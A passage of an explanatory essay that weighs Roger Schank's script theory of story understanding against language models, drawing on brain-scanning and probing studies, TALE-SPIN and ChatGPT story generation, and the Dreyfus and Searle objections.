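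Stories with two scripts running at once fit Schank's memory organization packets better than his original scripts, since he meant the packets to combine within a single experience. De Soares and colleagues found that some brain regions carried information about both scripts. The packets also imply that different situations share pieces, such as the waiting room, so entering a restaurant and entering an airport might have a piece in common. But Baldassano and colleagues averaged similarity over all four stages, which hides any such overlap.

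Masís-Obando, Norman and colleagues (2022) connected the brain patterns with memory in *Schema representations in distinct brain networks support narrative memory*. They analysed what the people in the restaurant and airport experiment said when they retold all 16 stories in the scanner. When the front part of a person's medial prefrontal cortex had shown a stronger script pattern during a story, that person later recalled more of its particular details. Bower and his colleagues, by contrast, had found false memories of standard events. A script may also give the reader places to attach what is new, as in Schank's Legal Seafood example, but Masís-Obando and colleagues say that their results do not test this explanation. The effect was also absent from the medial prefrontal cortex as a whole, and in the rear part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, stronger script patterns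 went with poorer recall.

Together, these studies make it likely that people use knowledge about the order of familiar events while they follow a story. They provide much less evidence about the form of that knowledge, because a pattern of blood flow that recurs whenever somebody orders food could come from a stored script or from more loosely organized knowledge.

The brain-scanning experiments also do not show that a machine needs scripts. Every participant already knew how restaurants work, so the experiments could not show whether a reader without that script would fail to understand. Even if people did need one, a machine might reach the same understanding by other means.

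### Events inside language models

Researchers can examine a language model far more closely than a brain, because they can record every number it computes. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from the model's internal state. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether a model writing a story carries information about events it has not yet written.

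Jung and colleagues had four open models write 500 stories each, instructed only to write a long story. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, marked 23,355 main events and labelled each as a change within a character, a change between characters, a change in the outside world, or some combination of these. In a check on 30 stories, at least two of three human judges accepted 92 per cent of the marked events. Jung and colleagues then recorded the writing model's internal state at the end of each event and trained probes to predict the labels of later events.

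To test whether the internal state contains more than is obvious from the story so far, they trained similar classifiers on numerical summaries of the text up to the same point. The table gives the scores for predicting the next event, where 1 is perfect. The base rate is the score for predictions based only on how common each label is.

| Model | Base rate | Best text summary | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
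| OLMo 3.1 | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The probes beat the base rate for at least four events ahead in every model, but they reliably beat the text summaries only for the next event. The longer-range predictions may therefore reflect little more than the kind of story, since a romance will keep producing changes between characters. A better summary of the text might also match the probes on the next event.

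Jung and colleagues also tried to change the stories by pushing OLMo's internal state in the direction that the probe associated with social events. This raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and pushing the opposite way lowered it by 24. In Gemma, which had the best probe scores, strong pushes in either direction reduced the share and often ruined the text. Evidently, finding information with a probe does not always make it possible to control what the model writes.

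These results fit Schank's claim about expectation only in that the models' states carry information about what kind of event comes next. They are not evidence for scripts, because a script predicts a specific event, such as the waiter bringing the food, while these probes predict only that something will change between two people.

SAM also kept a record of what had happened so far, but a language model might work without one. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models short texts in which someone puts objects into seven boxes, takes them out or moves them between boxes. In Schank's notation each step would be a PTRANS, and a program would update the object's location immediately. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the internal state of CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, just before it output the contents of one box.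 The probes detected whether an object was in that box with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, where chance is about 50. Their accuracy at identifying which box each object was in stayed below 30 per cent for the objects in the text, where chance is about 12.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts once the question is clear, rather than updating a picture of the world as they read. When an object is removed from a box, the models suppress the word for that object everywhere instead of cutting its link to that box, and Tang and colleagues confirmed that this leads to errors. However, the models were fairly old, and lists of boxes are very different from stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that language models keep track of people and things in natural narratives better than human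 readers do, though they could do this without a running record like SAM's.

Neither Jung and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues looked for a restaurant script inside a model, but researchers could do so by adapting the scanner experiments. They could give a model many restaurant and airport stories, compare its internal states at matching stages, and see whether the similarity survives when the content is the same and only the order differs. They could then alter the shared states and check whether the model still infers that the man ate his lobster, which is hard to do with human volunteers.

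## How later writers judge Schank's approach against language models

### Schank on Watson

Schank died on 29 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He left no known comment on ChatGPT or the earlier GPT-3, though he may have made one on social media. The closest substitute is his writing about Watson, a question-answering system that IBM advertised as able to understand, reason and learn.

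Schank (2015), in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, attacked a commercial in which Watson sums up the themes of Bob Dylan's songs as "time passes" and "love fades". Anyone who remembered the 1960s, he wrote, would have called Dylan a protest singer. "The Times They Are a-Changin'" mentions neither Vietnam nor civil rights, so a program that counts its words cannot connect the song to either. Schank also argued that people who learn a friend is buying a lot of sleeping pills think of suicide and hurry over to talk, because they know about the world. He was sure that Watson would not.

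Both examples show that readers need knowledge the text does not state, but not that a program can't learn it from other texts. Dylan's lyrics may never mention the civil rights movement, but many articles about him do, and language models train on those too. A current chatbot links Dylan with protest and responds to the sleeping pills with concern for the friend. Schank underestimated how much background knowledge a program could get from the statistics of words.

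Two months later, in *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI*, Schank (2016) criticised another commercial, in which Watson tells a teacher it has read that hers is the hardest job in the world. He asked how Watson had picked that remark over "teaching is something teachers do", which it had probably read too. He thought the choice required a model of small talk and of what the other person wants. A good teacher, he wrote, would have asked the woman what her problem was. A copywriter presumably wrote the dialogue, so the commercial is better evidence about IBM's marketing than about Watson. But Schank's question applies to any system that talks. Developers of chatbots train a network to predict text and then train it further on judgements of which replies are better. They don't write the model of conversation that Schank wanted, although the network may learn something that serves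 the same purpose.

It is harder to settle whether language models meet some of Schank's other demands. He wrote in the first post that a system can reason only if it has goals, plans, an understanding of what others believe and knowledge of past experiences, and that a point of view would help too. *Addressing the AI Hype* reprints his test of ten questions, which he thought anyone could answer easily and no computer could answer well. One asks what you would say first to Bob Dylan if you met him. A chatbot can easily suggest a good question, but it is less clear whether it would want the answer, and Schank offered no way to tell. According to Singularity Weblog's *The Call for a Storytelling Computer*, he also set a more practical standard, saying the right questions were whether a computer could make an interesting argument with you or teach you something. Many people now use chatbots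 for both.

Schank (2015), in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, wrote that machines would not think "any time soon", but left the possibility open. He introduced the ten questions by saying that he hoped someone would work out how a computer could answer them. He proposed case-based reasoning, which he said he had invented in the 1980s. A case-based program compares a new situation with earlier ones and changes what it knows as a result. A plain chatbot still falls short of this standard because its conversations do not change its weights.

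### A partner for language models

*In memoriam*, Lohr's February 2023 obituary for the New York Times, said that ChatGPT had no semblance of common sense. Lohr reported that computer scientists thought adding facts about the physical world and structured reasoning might help, an approach that could revive Schank's ideas. Kristian Hammond, an AI researcher at Northwestern and former student of Schank, told him that Schank's work "now has the partner technology, in large language models, to become real".

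Nearly four years later, this forecast has proved only partly right. Language models did not need Schank's structures to overcome the lack of common sense that Lohr described. By late 2026 the best models answered nearly all the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, and no leading developer is known to have used hand-written scripts to achieve this.

Hammond's idea of a partnership looks better when applied to memory. Some language-model agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, now store past cases outside the network. After each task, the agent records the task, what it did and whether that worked. When a new task comes in, it retrieves the most similar records and adds them to the model's prompt. Memento, an agent that Zhou and colleagues described in 2025, works this way and improves with experience while the model's weights stay fixed. Its designers call the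 method case-based reasoning.

In such a system the language model can do what Schank's laboratory could not: read a case in ordinary English and adapt it to new circumstances. Nobody has to translate the case into primitive acts or write rules for changing it. The system still resembles Schank's theory only loosely, because agents commonly retrieve records that are worded similarly to the new task. Schank wanted memory to index an experience by the expectation it violated. A visit to Legal Seafood, where customers were asked to pay early, would then come to mind when another restaurant asked for early payment, even if the two had nothing else in common.

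Other researchers think the models themselves need more structure. Macbeth and colleagues, who rebuilt SAM, write that language models lack human-like cognitive models of reasoning and understanding. They argue for this only briefly, citing work on hallucinations (confident false statements), weaknesses in mathematical reasoning, and the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

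The reversal curse is the mistake most relevant to Schank. Conceptual dependency rules out one form of it by design, since a program that stores John's gift to Mary also stores that Mary received it. The curse affects facts a model learns in training, but a model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can usually reverse it. Mistakes don't prove that a system lacks human-like structure. Bower's readers falsely remembered scenes from the doctor's office, and psychologists took this as evidence that the readers had scripts. Whether adding scripts to a language model would prevent its mistakes is a separate question, and Macbeth and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

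Moens, in *Deep Learning for Understanding of Narratives*, argues for a different kind of structure. She thinks hand-crafted symbols failed because they didn't scale and because they lost the shades of meaning that words take on in context, which neural networks capture very well. But she finds that the networks lack a reliable record of who is who, where everyone is and what has changed as a long story unfolds. For example, the record should show that a banana is gone once somebody has eaten it.

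She proposes keeping the network and adding to it. One addition is to label each mention of a character with an identity number, so that "the captain" and "she" carry the same tag. Another is a separate memory that the network learns to write to while reading and consult when answering a question. She rejects simply translating the story into a graph of symbols, which is close to what SAM did. Her diagnosis may already be out of date for text, given the 2026 report that language models track people and things in natural narratives better than human readers do. Her paper proposes a research programme and does not test whether these additions would help current models.

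### Learning instead of writing knowledge down

Rich Sutton, best known for his work on reinforcement learning, was less hopeful about built-in structure. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he found the same pattern in the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then progress levelled off. As computing became cheaper, general methods based on search and learning overtook the hand-built ones, often to the researchers' dismay.

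Schank's laboratory fits this description closely, since hand-coding more knowledge into FRUMP had improved it very little. Language models then gained a far wider range by training on text. As a forecast about engineering, Sutton's argument has proved much more accurate than Schank's belief that people had to work out how to represent the knowledge a machine needed.

Schank (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the field had not failed, because "no one actually ever tried" to build machines that are just like people. This is hard to accept as a defence of hand-coding, because Douglas Lenat's Cyc project tried hand-coding on a far larger scale than Schank's group did. The project began in 1984 and spent decades writing down everyday facts and rules, but it did not produce a program that could read stories in general.

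A better defence is that Schank was also making claims about people, and comparing how well his programs and language models perform cannot settle those claims. A calculator multiplies differently from a schoolchild, but that does not show that the child has no method. Evidence on whether people use scripts has to come from studying people, as in the memory experiments and brain scans.

This defence is only partial. Schank could not observe people's scripts directly. He inferred them partly from the argument that a listener could not otherwise connect entering a restaurant with ordering and paying. If a machine can make the same connection without a script, that argument is much weaker, even when applied to people. It remains strong only if the machine has learned something equivalent to a script, and researchers have not yet established whether language models have done so.

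Sutton's lesson also leaves open where the learned knowledge comes from. Language models learn about restaurants from text by people who had been to restaurants and arranged their accounts in an order other people could follow. Nobody had to write a restaurant script for the models, but the training text already contained human knowledge of restaurants.

### TALE-SPIN and ChatGPT

Story generation is a useful comparison because both approaches have produced complete systems for it. In *Story generation then and now*, the narrative scholar Marie-Laure Ryan compares ChatGPT with TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan wrote at Yale for his 1976 doctoral thesis in Schank's programme. She asks whether each system understands its own stories, whether the stories are interesting, and how many different ones it can produce from the resources it has.

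TALE-SPIN first sets up a small world of characters and objects, with facts such as who likes whom. It also has natural laws. To generate the fable of the fox and the crow, it needs the laws that singing requires an open mouth, that an open mouth no longer supports what it was holding, and that unsupported things fall. The user chooses a character and gives it a goal, such as satisfying its hunger, and the program plans backwards from that goal. To eat honey, a bear must get it, which means going to where it is, which means first finding out where that is, perhaps by asking a bird. The program then carries out the plan and updates its list of current facts after every event, and the story is a record of these changes.

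TALE-SPIN stores what each character believes separately from what is true. If Joe Bear thinks there is honey in a tree and there is none, he walks to the tree and his plan fails. If he asks a bird that dislikes him where to find honey, the bird won't tell him. The program's records therefore contain the reasons for each character's actions, but it has no interface for answering questions about them.

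The drawback is that Meehan had to supply every rule, including ones too obvious for anybody to think of. In one failed story, Joe Bear asks Irving Bird where to find honey. Irving refuses to tell him, so Joe offers him a worm for the answer. Joe doesn't know where to find a worm either, so he asks Irving, who refuses again. Joe then offers him a worm for telling him where to find one, and the exchange repeats forever. Meehan fixed this with a rule against giving a character a goal it already has.

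Stories that work can be just as unsatisfying. In one, John Bear is hungry, walks to a blueberry bush, takes the berries and is no longer hungry. Ryan thinks a plot becomes interesting when readers have to compare what happens with what a character intended or expected, and a plan that simply succeeds never requires this. TALE-SPIN can produce stories of deceit and failure, but it has no way to rate them above the blueberry story because the only goals it represents are its characters', not an author's.

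MINSTREL, a later program by Scott Turner, does have an author's goals. It starts from a theme, such as regretting a hasty impulse, and looks for events to fit. To get the knight Lancelot to a place where he will see his beloved kissing another man, it adapts a stored story in which a man walks his dog and unexpectedly meets a friend, replacing the dog with a horse and the meeting with the kiss. Ryan likens this method, called case-based reasoning, to language models, which also make new stories out of old ones. The likeness is limited because MINSTREL retrieves a particular story from memory, while a language model normally works from weights that don't store each story separately.

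ChatGPT is far more fluent than either program and has a much wider range. Ryan also rejects the view that it strings words together without understanding them. She asked it every question she could think of about the characters' motives in "The Fox and the Crow" and found no fault in its answers. It did worse at keeping its own stories consistent, and when she pointed out a contradiction, its attempts to fix it were often muddled. She found its characters psychologically weak and its endings unsatisfying. Her tests were informal and she does not say which version she used, so these weaknesses may not apply to current models.

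The fable is also an easy test because it is one of the most retold stories in the world, and ChatGPT could have learned the answers along with the text. Questions about an altered story are harder to answer from memory. In January 2023, a user asked ChatGPT for a story about a hero and got one about Princess Aurora, who calms a dragon by singing. He then had ChatGPT retell it with other heroes. Henry the Eloquent calmed the dragon by talking to it. William the Lazy sent his knights and gave advice from the safety of his castle. When the user replaced the princess with a giant chocolate milkshake, ChatGPT changed the dragon to a heatwave and the helpless knights to melting ice cream and cakes.

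In each version, one change led to others that fit it. The user interpreted the stories as having frames with slots for the hero, the threat and the remedy, much like the roles in a script, although nobody had programmed these frames. He found the same five stages in all the stories: an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution and a celebration.

The retellings show that ChatGPT treats a story as more than a series of likely words, since melting desserts are rarely the victims in rescue stories. They are weaker evidence for frames. The original story was in the conversation each time, so ChatGPT could have produced the same result through a general ability to copy a pattern and adjust its parts, with no structure specific to stories. The five stages are also labels that a human reader applied afterwards. In TALE-SPIN, by contrast, anyone can point to the line of code that holds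 a character's goal. Ryan therefore values the old program because it exposes the layer of knowledge beneath a story, which language models use without revealing it.

### Dreyfus and Searle

Joe Bear's endless bargaining illustrates an objection that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made to Schank's scripts in the 1970s. A program with a restaurant script can answer questions that the script's author foresaw, such as whether the customer ate, but not whether the waitress walked to the table forwards or backwards, or whether the customer put the food in his mouth or his ear. Anyone who has understood the story can answer these questions at once. Dreyfus argued that a program that cannot answer them has not understood restaurants at all, and that its right answers are a kind of trick. Adding the missing facts to the script does not solve the problem, because there is always another obvious question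 that nobody thought of.

Language models greatly weaken this objection as a case against machines, because they routinely answer questions of this sort without anyone having to foresee them. The objection still holds against scripts written by hand, and the history of FRUMP supports it. Dreyfus also believed that everyday understanding depends more on skill than on stored facts, and that people acquire the skill by having bodies and living among others. Language models succeed without an explicit list of facts, which fits the first belief, but they also do so without a body, which counts against the second. Ryan agrees with Dreyfus on one point, suggesting that ChatGPT's characters are weak because its information about life comes only from texts.

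The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection, which does not depend on gaps in the program's knowledge. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used Schank's work as his main example. He described a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Schank's machines could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger. Searle asked whether this showed that they understood the story.

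Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People pass in more Chinese symbols, with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing others back. Without his knowledge, they call the first batch a script, the next a story and the last questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. Even if his answers became as good as a native speaker's, he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running Schank's program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so it understands nothing either.

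The most common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders can say that he now contains a second system, which understands Chinese although the English speaker does not. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in this second system is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute. But Searle's own argument relies on what the English speaker would notice about himself, which is poor evidence about a system whose workings he cannot interpret.

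Searle's Chinese room argument stays the same if a language model replaces Schank's program. The man in the room would follow rules made of billions of numbers, which he would multiply and add. Searle said that nothing depended on the details of Schank's programs, and he already assumed that the answers were perfect, so neither better answers nor the discovery of a restaurant script inside a neural network could refute him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* says he aimed to show that digital computers cannot understand language "now or in the future", and Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), published two months after his death, applied the argument to current AI. Readers who found the systems reply convincing in 1980 can apply it unchanged to a language model.

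Searle also denied that Schank's program helped to explain how people understand stories. He accepted that this was an empirical possibility but saw "not the slightest reason" to believe it. The brain-scanning experiments have since given some reason to think that people use knowledge of familiar sequences of events when they follow a story, though not that they do it by manipulating formal symbols, as SAM did.
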